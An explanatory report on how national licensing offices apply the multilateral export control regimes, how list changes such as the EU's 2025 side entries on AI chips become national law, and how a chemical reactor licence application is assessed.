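# How national export licensing agencies apply multilateral control lists, and whether they could administer AI obligations

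## The control regimes and the offices that apply them

Export controls are laws that require a company or university to get its government's permission, called an export licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Weapons generally need a licence, as do many dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives examples including aluminium alloys, bearings, lasers and machine tools. The main supplier states agree on most of these items through four control regimes, informal groups that decide by consensus which items are sensitive and on what conditions their members should export them. Each regime publishes its own control lists, which define the items by technical parameters. The regimes don't issue licences themselves, so a national licensing office grants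 or refuses each application.

National licensing offices must apply the multilateral control lists to individual exports. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that the British office issued 250 permanent licences for chemical manufacturing equipment under a single list entry in 2025. The entry exists because diplomats and chemists from some forty countries agreed that certain reaction vessels, pumps and valves could be used to make nerve agents as well as pesticides. They did not discuss any of the 250 sales, so officials in London had to decide for each one whether the equipment matched the entry and whether the buyer should have it.

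Exporters cannot ship goods while officials are deciding on their license applications. In 2026, American companies, including chipmakers, were waiting several months for approval to ship to foreign buyers, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Exporters surveyed in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported longer reviews and less information about where their applications stood.

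The most common British export licence lets one exporter send specified items to a specified recipient, up to a stated quantity. A broader kind, the open licence, covers many shipments by the same exporter, usually for up to five years.

### Four regimes and their origins

The broadest regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, descends from a Cold War embargo. From 1950, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a group of 17 states led by the United States, kept militarily useful goods away from communist countries. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM had no treaty or charter, and its staff of about 30 worked from an annex of the US embassy in Paris. The end of the Cold War removed the reason for the embargo, and the members dissolved COCOM on 31 March 1994, but they kept using its lists at home until they had a successor.

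By September 1995 Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, all former targets of the old embargo, had joined the talks. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, the first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus, and the members finished their founding document only in July.

Wassenaar has 42 participating states and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its munitions list has 22 categories. Its dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics (Category 3) and computers (Category 4), so the regime had categories for advanced chips long before the term "AI chip" was used. Members revise the lists every year, adding and removing items. At the December 2025 plenary, they clarified the entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered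 militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in May 1974. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* shows that Kissinger, then US secretary of state, chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference. Seven suppliers met in London in 1975, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and the group's first guidelines appeared in 1978.

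Those guidelines came with a "trigger list" of items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Selling one triggers a requirement for safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then met only irregularly until 1991, when it became clear that Iraq, a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had found a way round the list. Iraq had set out to buy ordinary industrial items that the guidelines did not cover and build the controlled equipment from them. The group does not name Iraq in its own account. In 1992 it added a second list, for dual-use items.

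Before adding an entry to that second list, members ask whether proliferators have sought the item, whether governments can control it, and whether a control would be effective. They consider the number of suppliers and the size of the non-nuclear trade. These are sensible questions about any candidate for control, including AI. The group has 48 participating governments, more than any other regime.

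The third regime, the Australia Group, began as a response to the use of chemical weapons. In early 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used them in its war with Iran, and that at least some of the precursor chemicals had come through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with their own export controls, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences between them. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the controls, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985, according to the group's *About us*. The group added biological agents in the early 1990s, after evidence that weapons programmes were diverting dual-use materials, and later widened its lists of production equipment. It has 42 member countries plus the European Union.

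The remaining regime, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers missiles, drones and other systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

In three of these cases, governments tightened or extended controls after someone had obtained something the controls should have blocked. The exception was COCOM, which had a named adversary.

### Consensus without legal obligation

None of the four regimes is based on a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls itself voluntary and has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records and circulates its papers. Members of the Australia Group take on no legally binding obligations. The secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement describes decisions there as "politically binding", so a government that ignored one would displease its partners but would not breach international law. According to the Nuclear Threat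 Initiative, Wassenaar also has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

Binding law requires some export controls. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbids every party to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to maintain export controls against weapons of mass destruction. But a customs officer cannot apply a phrase like "especially designed or prepared" without knowing which pumps and alloys it covers. Informal bodies took on the task of specifying them, first the Zangger Committee, a subset of treaty members that began work in 1971, and then the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Nuclear controls therefore combine a short legal duty that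 changes very rarely with a long technical list that members can revise without ratifying anything. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, but Wassenaar's dual-use list, which covers chips, has no equivalent treaty behind it.

All the regimes decide by consensus, so one member can block any change to a list. Russia has used that power in Wassenaar to block new entries since its invasion of Ukraine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that Wassenaar, unlike COCOM, gives members no veto over list revisions, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus rule. It also correctly notes that each Wassenaar member can choose whether to follow the consensus, so national practices can diverge.

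That discretion is written into the founding text, the Initial Elements, which the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) adopted at its July plenary. Under the Initial Elements, the decision to transfer or deny any item is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and members carry out every measure "on the basis of national discretion". Later documents repeat the point. For example, an advisory paper on destabilising build-ups of weapons, in a collection from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), opens by restating that licensing decisions remain under national control.

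The other regimes also leave licensing decisions to their members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes no collective decisions on licence applications. In its June 2026 plenary statement, the Australia Group (2026) affirmed that participants keep "sovereign control" over licensing and enforcement and judge proliferation risks for themselves. Members tell one another about certain refusals, but a government that later receives a similar application still makes its own decision.

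The control lists bind exporters through national law. Britain derives its dual-use list from the regimes, and an exporter who ships a listed item from Britain without a licence breaks British law. Many countries outside the regimes copy the lists too. In *General Debate Statement*, Wassenaar's head of secretariat, Molnár (2026), called the lists a "public good" open to any country, and Wassenaar holds regular discussions with 45 non-members. The force of the obligation depends on the office that administers the law in each country.

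### Where the licensing office sits

Some governments house the licensing office in the foreign ministry, others in the defence or economics ministry, and a few have made it autonomous, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The national implementation of export controls*. In 2015, the country table in King's College London's *Dual use controls and license authorities of non-EU states* listed a defence office in Australia, the foreign ministry in Norway, the economic affairs secretariat in Switzerland and a dedicated council in South Africa. The table illustrates this variety but is less reliable for identifying each country's licensing office, since its entry for the United States is a State Department office that does not license dual-use goods.

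Arrangements vary less among the five countries below, all important to trade in AI technology. Each has its dual-use licensing office in or under the ministry responsible for trade or the economy, but the countries differ in how much say other ministries have.

| Country | Who licenses dual-use exports | Who else takes part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Department of Commerce | Departments of Defense, Energy and State |
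| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence; cyber security and energy specialists on some cases |
| Germany | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), under the economics ministry | Economics ministry and Foreign Office on politically sensitive cases |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Foreign and defence ministries where a case calls for it |
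| China | Ministry of Commerce | Other state departments where a case calls for it |

The American system gives departments outside the licensing agency the most formal power. Defense, Energy and State may each review any application that reaches BIS, though they can waive review of types of cases that don't interest them. Each reviewing department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case moves up through a dispute procedure set by a 1995 executive order, and BIS records the result.

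*Export Controls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that BIS did not give the other departments it consults ready access to all the relevant information. Officials in those departments also said that BIS had removed agreed licence conditions without asking them. The consultation procedure covers only licences, but BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that specified transactions now need a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in July 2026 that such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the three departments, S&P Global reported.

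Britain brings its ministries into one unit. The business secretary decides each case on advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Foreign Office looks at sanctions, human rights, the laws of war and regional stability. The Ministry of Defence considers whether somebody could use the item against British or allied forces. The two jointly lead on the risk of diversion, where goods end up with someone other than the stated buyer. The energy department advises on nuclear and chemical cases, and the National Cyber Security Centre on sensitive communications and computer technology. None of the advisers named in the annual report has AI as its brief, though the National Cyber Security Centre comes closest.

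Unlike BIS, the British unit handles military goods as well as dual-use ones. In the United States the State Department licenses most munitions itself.

BAFA decides routine German cases on its own and refers politically sensitive ones to the ministries. METI decides in its own name under Japan's foreign exchange and trade law, and other ministries contribute opinions. China's Ministry of Commerce reviews applications alone or with other departments, under dual-use regulations in force since December 2024. Outsiders have much less information about these three countries than about the United States, where auditors publish their findings, and it is hard to tell how often a second ministry changes the outcome.

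The United States, Britain, Germany and Japan belong to all four regimes. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the Australia Group. It therefore has no vote on Wassenaar's control list, which covers chips, and no part in the confidential exchanges around it. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, participates in none of the regimes. An AI agreement that needed both the United States and China could copy Wassenaar's methods but would need a different membership.

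### What AI adds

The people who designed these regimes were thinking about weapons and the machinery for making them. AI has reached the licensing offices through two different items, chips and model weights. An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications in parallel, which is most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The largest data centres link many thousands of these chips. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

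AI chips resemble the goods licensing officers already handle, because they are physical products with few makers and must cross a border to reach a foreign buyer. Model weights are a file, which anyone with a copy can copy again. A customer abroad may not need to import either, because it can rent the chips or use the model over a network. The regimes have made little progress on any of this. The Australia Group's 2026 plenary discussed AI as an emerging technology and noted "both its benefits and risks".

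An international agreement on AI would need a body in each country to carry out that country's duties. Licensing offices are an obvious candidate because they already use shared lists to make decisions about particular buyers and have the legal power to refuse applications. Are they suited to AI duties in general, or only to those that resemble controlling the export of a machine? And how much does their capacity vary? Governments could accept the same duty but assign it to offices with very different abilities to carry it out.

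## Turning an agreed list into national law

When a control regime adds an item to its list, the change does not bind exporters until a government writes it into national law. The changes that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2025 took almost a year to become law in the EU and Britain.

### From a proposal to a plenary decision

*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes a thirteen-section form on which a government proposes a change to a control list, setting its wording beside the current text. The government must explain whether the item is a key element of some military capability, whether buyers can already get it from non-members, whether governments could control it, and whether another regime covers it. The idea may come from a defence ministry, a company whose foreign competitors face no control, or a licensing officer who has to keep explaining a confusing entry,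 but only a government can submit the proposal. A 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, argued that the lasers had become light and efficient enough to make a portable weapon for dazzling people.

Governments circulate their proposals in early March. The Experts Group, made up of technical specialists from the member states, meets for two weeks in June and refers difficult proposals to smaller working groups. A poll at the end of the meeting records each state's position. Over the summer, the specialists look for parameters and values that every state can accept. The group meets again in the autumn and sends the proposals it has agreed on to the December plenary, which ratifies them. In Evans's account, there were about 60 proposals in an average year, and an unwritten rule required sponsors to withdraw and reformulate any proposal still under discussion after three years.

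The other regimes revise their lists less. The Australia Group had no standard form for proposing changes and considered fewer than a dozen a year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made few changes to its trigger list from the 1970s until a review that began in 2010. Over three years, members approved 54 of about 120 proposals in that review.

Even when nobody objects, a change takes at least a year to get from proposal to national law. That delay is tolerable for valves, but it was a serious problem for computers. In the 1980s the Cold War embargo group COCOM tried to define them, but designers kept producing architectures that its definitions missed. COCOM eventually settled on a measure it had invented, "composite theoretical performance". No manufacturer used it, so companies had to make new measurements to learn whether they needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the measure, and by the 1990s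 its members were guessing how fast computers would be two years later, when the threshold they were negotiating would apply. Networking then allowed people to assemble a supercomputer from machines that were not subject to export controls.

The current measure, "adjusted peak performance", is also dated. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines it by operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. AI chips mostly operate on much shorter numbers, so a chip can be excellent for AI but score modestly on this measure. Governments that wanted to control AI chips needed a new entry with a different measure of performance.

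### How the 2025 changes reached national law

The EU's dual-use list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, which directly binds exporters in all 27 member states. The European Commission can amend the annex through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within two months.

More than nine of the eleven and a half months between the Wassenaar plenary and the EU update taking effect passed before the two-month period for objections began. The plenary ended on 4 December 2025. According to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), national officials had a working paper for a meeting on 27 January 2026 and a revised one for a meeting on 21 April. The Commission adopted the update on 14 September. It appeared in the Official Journal as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November and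 took effect the next day, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

That timetable is normal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives dates for six updates of the list between October 2021 and September 2025, each published nine to thirteen weeks after adoption. The Commission's power to make these updates had a first term of five years, which ended on 9 September 2026, five days before it adopted that year's update. In July it had asked for a tacit extension of another five years.

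Britain uses a statutory instrument, a regulation that ministers make and lay before Parliament. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) warned companies on 23 October. According to an updated text reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), ministers laid SI 2026/1150 on 3 November, and its provisions were due to take effect on 1 December, as Wassenaar's members were preparing to agree the next year's changes. The instrument amends Britain's copy of a 2009 EU regulation that the EU has repealed. Exporters in Northern Ireland remain under the EU's dual-use rules, so the new EU entries applied to them eleven days before the date set for Great Britain.

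The United States has no such annual schedule. BIS amends the Commerce Control List, the American dual-use list, by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, and it sometimes spreads one plenary's decisions over several rules. Most of the changes agreed at Wassenaar in December 2017 entered American law in October 2018, but one of the most contested took until 2021. Japan amends its list by cabinet order. Evans notes that some countries' laws refer directly to the Wassenaar list, so changes apply there at once. A newly listed item can therefore need a licence in one member state for almost a year before it needs one in another, which gives a buyer who follows the plenary's announcements time to order it from the second state.

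Translation errors can also change the rules. In June 2026 the European Commission corrected eight language versions of Annex I in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... correcting certain language versions* (2026). The Dutch, Greek, Slovenian and Swedish texts misdescribed the vacuum in an entry on additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) equipment. The Irish and Swedish texts named the wrong type of metal in an entry on chipmaking equipment. The Hungarian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Swedish definitions of a nuclear reactor had been wrong since an amendment of October 2021. The Commission acknowledged that all the errors affected the substance of the provisions. A Swedish licensing officer who followed the Swedish text exactly would have applied a different control from a colleague in Denmark.

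### The intrusion software control

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added controls on the tools behind commercial spyware. This is the best-known case of an agreed text causing trouble as it became national law, though it involved no mistranslation. Britain had proposed an entry requiring a licence for such sales after researchers found products of the companies Gamma and Hacking Team on the devices of activists and journalists.

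The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to either extract or change data, or modify a program's normal execution path so that the program would run instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because that would have made anyone travelling with an infected laptop an exporter.

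The definition also fits an ordinary exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Attackers write exploits, but so do researchers who report flaws, because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is real. In export control, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A researcher in Texas who explained an exploit in detail to a software company in Germany might therefore be exporting controlled technology. The general exemption for information "in the public domain" was little help, because researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it.

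The EU adopted the wording at the end of 2014 without much protest. BIS published a draft in May 2015 that used nearly the same words but attached a much stricter licensing policy. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and few of the usual licence exceptions would have applied. BIS also proposed a presumption of denial for products with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

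BIS received almost 300 comments on the draft. Security companies pointed out that it would cover penetration-testing products, which customers use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. Multinationals would have needed licences to share details of a security flaw with their own engineers abroad, and in some cases with foreign engineers in the same American office, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Google said it might need thousands of licences. BIS replied that it did not intend to control the reporting of flaws as such, but researchers could hardly rely on that because the draft's technology entry covered the information they exchanged.

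Both the American officials and the text they had received seem to have been at fault. The stricter licensing policy was an American addition, which explains why the protests came from the United States. But the agreed entry was itself broad, and BIS could not narrow its rule without departing from that entry. In 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate. It brought security specialists into its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had run programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. The first round of talks failed to secure the main changes, but the members agreed on them in December 2017.

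The revised text narrowed the entries on systems and software from "operation" and "communication" to "command and control", which describes the server from which an operator directs spyware on many phones. A company selling a spyware control system still needed a licence, but the text exempted software limited to delivering updates with the owner's or administrator's permission. Most importantly for researchers, the technology controls no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it) or "cyber incident response" (exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack).

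BIS published its rule in October 2021, with a new exception that allowed most exports to most countries without a licence. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. For most of that time, the control applied to European exporters but not to American ones, even though the United States and European governments had joined the same consensus.

No one involved opposed controlling spyware, but the drafters had described a technique that both spyware and defenders use. The mistake could be fixed only because every Wassenaar member, including Russia, agreed to the new wording in 2017. Controls on AI model weights could run into a similar drafting problem.

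### What governments did when Russia blocked additions

Evans reported in 2014 that several states had used the veto to block all list changes in a given year to make a wider political point. Russia's obstruction since its invasion of Ukraine has lasted much longer, but it is selective. The December 2025 plenary still agreed its usual revisions, including some on seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites. The Wassenaar Arrangement did not mention chips or quantum computers in its summary of those changes.

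Governments that wanted to control the blocked items began to do so nationally. *EU updates dual-use control list*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering certain emerging technologies. The United States added quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other items in September 2024. BIS waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to follow.

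National lists were a poor substitute inside the EU. Goods move freely between member states, so an exporter could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not and ship it abroad from there. The European Commission warned of this "forum shopping" and of an "incoherent patchwork" of rules, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). EU law contains a partial remedy, which lets each government choose whether to require authorisation for items on another member state's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission publishes a compilation of the lists for this purpose, most recently in July 2026.

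The Commission preferred a common list. In May 2024 its trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed the member states' commitment to put into EU law controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024). But the Commission says it has no legal authority to create uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on surveillance technology. It can amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes.

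The solution depended on a generous reading of that phrase. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar itself had not adopted these commitments. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) describes them as commitments made by Wassenaar members that "have not yet been added" to its list, and treats them as sufficient. The argument is ingenious but a little strained, not least because Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, and the first common entries took effect on 15 November 2025.

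Other governments introduced controls at about the same time. New Zealand introduced national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing on 30 October, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025). On 16 December, Britain, which had already adopted some of the controls, added entries similar to the EU's, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

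### Which entries came from the regimes

The number of an EU control list entry usually shows where the control comes from. In 3A501, the "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for equipment and components. The last three digits indicate the source. Numbers below 100 come from Wassenaar, the 100s from the Missile Technology Control Regime, the 200s from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 300s from the Australia Group. The EU created the 500s in 2025 for items that the regimes had not agreed to control. The table combines the entries identified by Aalto University's *Summary of amendments to Annex 1 in November 2025* (2025), Hogan Lovells and AEB.

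| EU entry | What it covers | EU update | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B352.j | Peptide synthesisers | 2025 | Australia Group |
| 2B510 | Additive manufacturing equipment | 2025 | Side commitments |
| 2E503.g | Technology for developing or producing coating systems | 2025 | Side commitments |
| 3A501 | Electronic components, including advanced computing chips | 2025, extended in 2026 | Side commitments |
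| 3B501 | Chipmaking equipment | 2025, extended in 2026 | Side commitments |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers | 2025 | Side commitments |

The entry number for peptide synthesisers places them among the Australia Group's controls, which Russia cannot veto because it is not a member. WorldECR's account of the 2025 update gives the wrong impression by listing them with the technologies that the EU added to get round Russia's veto.

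Both updates added controls on advanced computing chips. The 2025 update introduced a category for advanced computing circuits and electronic assemblies, and the 2026 update added more, including some chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB places the expanded list of integrated circuits in 3A501, along with new entries for rotary encoders and semiconductor power switches. In 3B501, the same update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The new control on mullite-reinforced ceramic composites, by contrast, probably came from the Wassenaar regime, whose plenary had revised its entries on ceramic composites.

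British documents support this division. The notice on SI 2026/1150 separates changes agreed in the regimes' 2025 reviews from updates on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, which it attributes to Britain's "wider international commitments". The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) prints a code letter, such as W for Wassenaar, beneath each classification that originates in a regime, so exporters can see which controls were agreed by consensus. Licensing officers enforce both kinds of control in the same way.

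### Does the side list preserve the regime or weaken it?

The new entries arguably continue the regime's work. Russia's veto led a growing number of states to adopt controls that members had already "proposed and discussed within the WA", according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls* by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. On this view, the expert work went ahead as usual and only the last step failed. The new entries use the regime's format, and members could move them into the main list if Russia stopped blocking them. Like the consensus entries, they apply to exports to every country outside the EU. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) still called the multilateral approach "the first best way" to develop export controls.

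Critics think the purpose of the controls has changed. *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* (2025), by the law firm CMS, called the 2025 update a step towards "a broader economic security toolkit". The history of controls on chipmaking equipment gives that view some support. The United States pressed the Netherlands for years to restrict sales to China by the Dutch company ASML, and in October 2023 extended its own controls to older machines that only ASML makes. One argument for common EU controls was that they would protect individual governments from this kind of pressure. An entry can be aimed at a country without naming it, and SIPRI has warned that widespread controls aimed at particular states, or at purely strategic interests, could undermine the legitimacy of the regimes.

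Coverage is also narrower without a consensus entry, which is a political commitment for every Wassenaar member, including India, South Africa and Türkiye. The EU's memorandum records the commitments of its member states and names no partners outside the EU, so an exporter or a foreign licensing office has to work out from national laws which countries have adopted which controls.

The regime has survived this arrangement so far. The EU's first side entries took effect less than three weeks before the December 2025 plenary, but Russia still joined the consensus on that year's ordinary changes. The precedent is the greater risk, because any group of members can now respond to a veto by legislating together, and a government that expects this has less reason to compromise in the Experts Group. But if the EU had waited for consensus, its list would not have covered advanced computing chips.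 Governments drafting an AI agreement would face the same choice if they required unanimity for every technical update.

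## Deciding a licence application

Suppose a company in the English Midlands wants to sell a chemical reactor vessel to a pesticide maker abroad. The vessel is a glass-lined steel tank with a total internal volume of 6,300 litres. The lining protects the steel from acids. The buyer's country does not belong to the Australia Group, and the order came through a trading company in a third country. British officials decide many cases like this each year.

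The company applies online. It must say who will use the vessel and for what, and supply enough technical detail for government specialists to compare the vessel with the control lists. A chart in the UK government's annual report for 2025 shows the next steps. The business department sorts the application, an intelligence team runs additional checks, and a technical unit checks the classification. A licensing officer reviews the file before consulting other ministries.

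### Comparing the vessel with the list

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels with a total internal volume of more than 100 litres and less than 20,000 litres, if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a listed material. These materials include glass, fluoropolymers (plastics or rubbers with more than 35% fluorine), tantalum, titanium, zirconium, niobium, nickel, alloys with more than 40% nickel, and alloys with more than 25% nickel and 20% chromium. All of them resist corrosion, which matters because making nerve agents involves chemicals that would corrode ordinary steel.

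The 6,300-litre vessel meets both conditions, so it needs a licence under entry 2B350, the code that the British, EU and American lists all use for this equipment. If its design were changed slightly, the list would no longer cover it.

| Vessel | On the list? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glass-lined reactor, 6,300 litres | Yes | Meets both conditions |
| Glass-lined reactor, 19,900 litres | Yes | Just under the upper limit |
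| Glass-lined reactor, 20,000 litres | No | The volume must be less than 20,000 litres |
| Glass-lined storage tank, 20,000 litres | Yes | The entry for tanks has no upper limit |
| Reactor in ordinary stainless steel (about 10% nickel), 6,300 litres | No | Too little nickel |
| Reactor in an alloy with 45% nickel, 6,300 litres | Yes | More than 40% nickel |

A sales brochure may not show whether a reactor needs a licence. The entry is based on the vessel's total internal volume, but a manufacturer may advertise the working volume, which is how much liquid the vessel can safely process. A reactor advertised at 18,000 litres could have more than 20,000 litres of internal space and need no licence. At the lower end of the controlled range, a reactor advertised at 95 litres could have enough internal space to need one.

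The officer also has to decide whether the vessel is a reactor or a storage tank. A 25,000-litre glass-lined vessel needs a licence if it is a storage tank but not if it is a reactor, although a customer could probably store chemicals in either.

Because of the words "all surfaces", the vessel would also arguably fall outside the list if the company built in a permanent outlet of ordinary stainless steel. A steel gasket would not change its status, because the list disregards the materials of interchangeable seals. For valves of certain sizes, a casing in a listed material is enough, even if the interchangeable closing part is made of something else. The reactor entry has no such provision. This gap is of limited use to a buyer, though, because the vessel would corrode at the outlet.

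Under the list's general notes, an exporter cannot avoid the control by installing a listed vessel in an unlisted plant if the vessel is the plant's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Governments decide whether it is the principal element by weighing the quantity, value and know-how involved. The list also exempts equipment for civil uses such as food processing, but only if its design makes it unsuitable for handling chemical weapons agents or their controlled precursors, so a pesticide reactor would probably not be exempt.

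Exporters often apply when they don't need to. The British office recorded 15,010 decisions on standard individual licences in 2025, and in 2,865 of them (19%) it found that the goods needed no licence. An exporter who wrongly concludes that a vessel is not on the list never applies, so this more dangerous mistake does not appear in the statistics. A company in doubt can ask first. In the United States, BIS commits to answering classification requests within 14 days.

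Any control based on a numerical threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design products that fall just outside it. This applies to both chips and chemical reactors, but a chip designer can change a product's specification much faster than a chemical engineer can change what a reaction requires.

### Judging the buyer and the intermediary

Classification establishes only that the sale needs a licence. The officer then has to judge whether the pesticide maker is the real end user and will use the vessel to make pesticides.

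The assessment starts with the end-user undertaking, a signed statement about who will use the goods and for what. Britain revised its form and guidance in July 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). The form is useful because a false statement may later help to prove an offence, but a dishonest buyer will sign it too.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), governments should consider whether the item suits the stated end use and whether that end use suits the end user. The same reasoning works for chemical equipment. A 6,300-litre glass-lined reactor makes sense for an established pesticide maker, but less so for a company that has never made chemicals or one that has ordered five when its buildings could hold two.

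The trading company needs separate attention because it may be an ordinary agent or may exist to hide the real customer. To judge the risk of diversion, British officials consider whether the recipient country has effective export controls and the technical ability to use the goods, and whether somebody could copy them. The Foreign Office can also consult its embassies and reports from campaign groups and the press.

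Intelligence helps most when a buyer has a history. If the buyer is a trading company registered last month, the absence of adverse information about it means very little.

Governments can also visit the buyer before deciding on a licence. American officials sometimes make a pre-licence check to verify the buyer's identity and reliability, and if the buyer or its government prevents the visit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes that into account. Such checks are rare. According to the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS completed 54 of them that year and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, which is fewer than two checks for every thousand applications. BIS made far more visits after goods had shipped.

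Under American rules, an exporter with a BIS licence can usually replace an intermediate consignee (a company that handles the goods on the way) with another in the destination country without notifying BIS. This saves paperwork when a freight agent changes, but it leaves a small gap because BIS did not review the new company as part of the original application.

The control lists determine which sales reach Britain's licensing office, but officials usually refuse a licence because of the buyer and rarely because of the item alone. Officials refused 508 individual licences in 2025, and in 437 of those cases (86%) they cited a risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use. They did not cite Britain's commitments under the non-proliferation treaties and control regimes in any of the 508, though they count refusals under the weapons of mass destruction catch-all separately.

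### Unlisted items and catch-all controls

If the Midlands company offered a 20,000-litre version of the reactor, the control list would not require a licence, but a catch-all control might. British law requires a licence for an unlisted item if the government has told the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or if the exporter knows or suspects this. A second catch-all covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and ministers extended it to more kinds of user in 2022.

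The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all for unlisted items to its guidelines in 2004. It calls for a licence requirement only where the items may be intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", while the group's rules for listed items also guard against fuel-cycle plants outside international safeguards. National law can require licences in more cases.

A catch-all needs no technical threshold, so a government can apply it to a product that no control regime has discussed. But a catch-all works only if someone knows or suspects the end use before the goods leave. An exporter who has no suspicion and receives no warning can lawfully ship the 20,000-litre reactor.

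Britain tries to reduce this problem with a service that lets exporters ask whether officials have concerns about a particular customer. In 2025, officials completed 9,827 enquiries and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern and recommending that the exporter apply for a licence. These letters are advisory, unlike American is-informed letters, which are binding.

Catch-alls account for a substantial share of British refusals. In 2025, officials cited the military end-use control in 194 refusals and the weapons of mass destruction control in 34. They can cite several grounds in one decision, so the two figures may overlap. The flexibility of these controls creates uncertainty for exporters, who cannot tell from any published list whether a given sale will need a licence.

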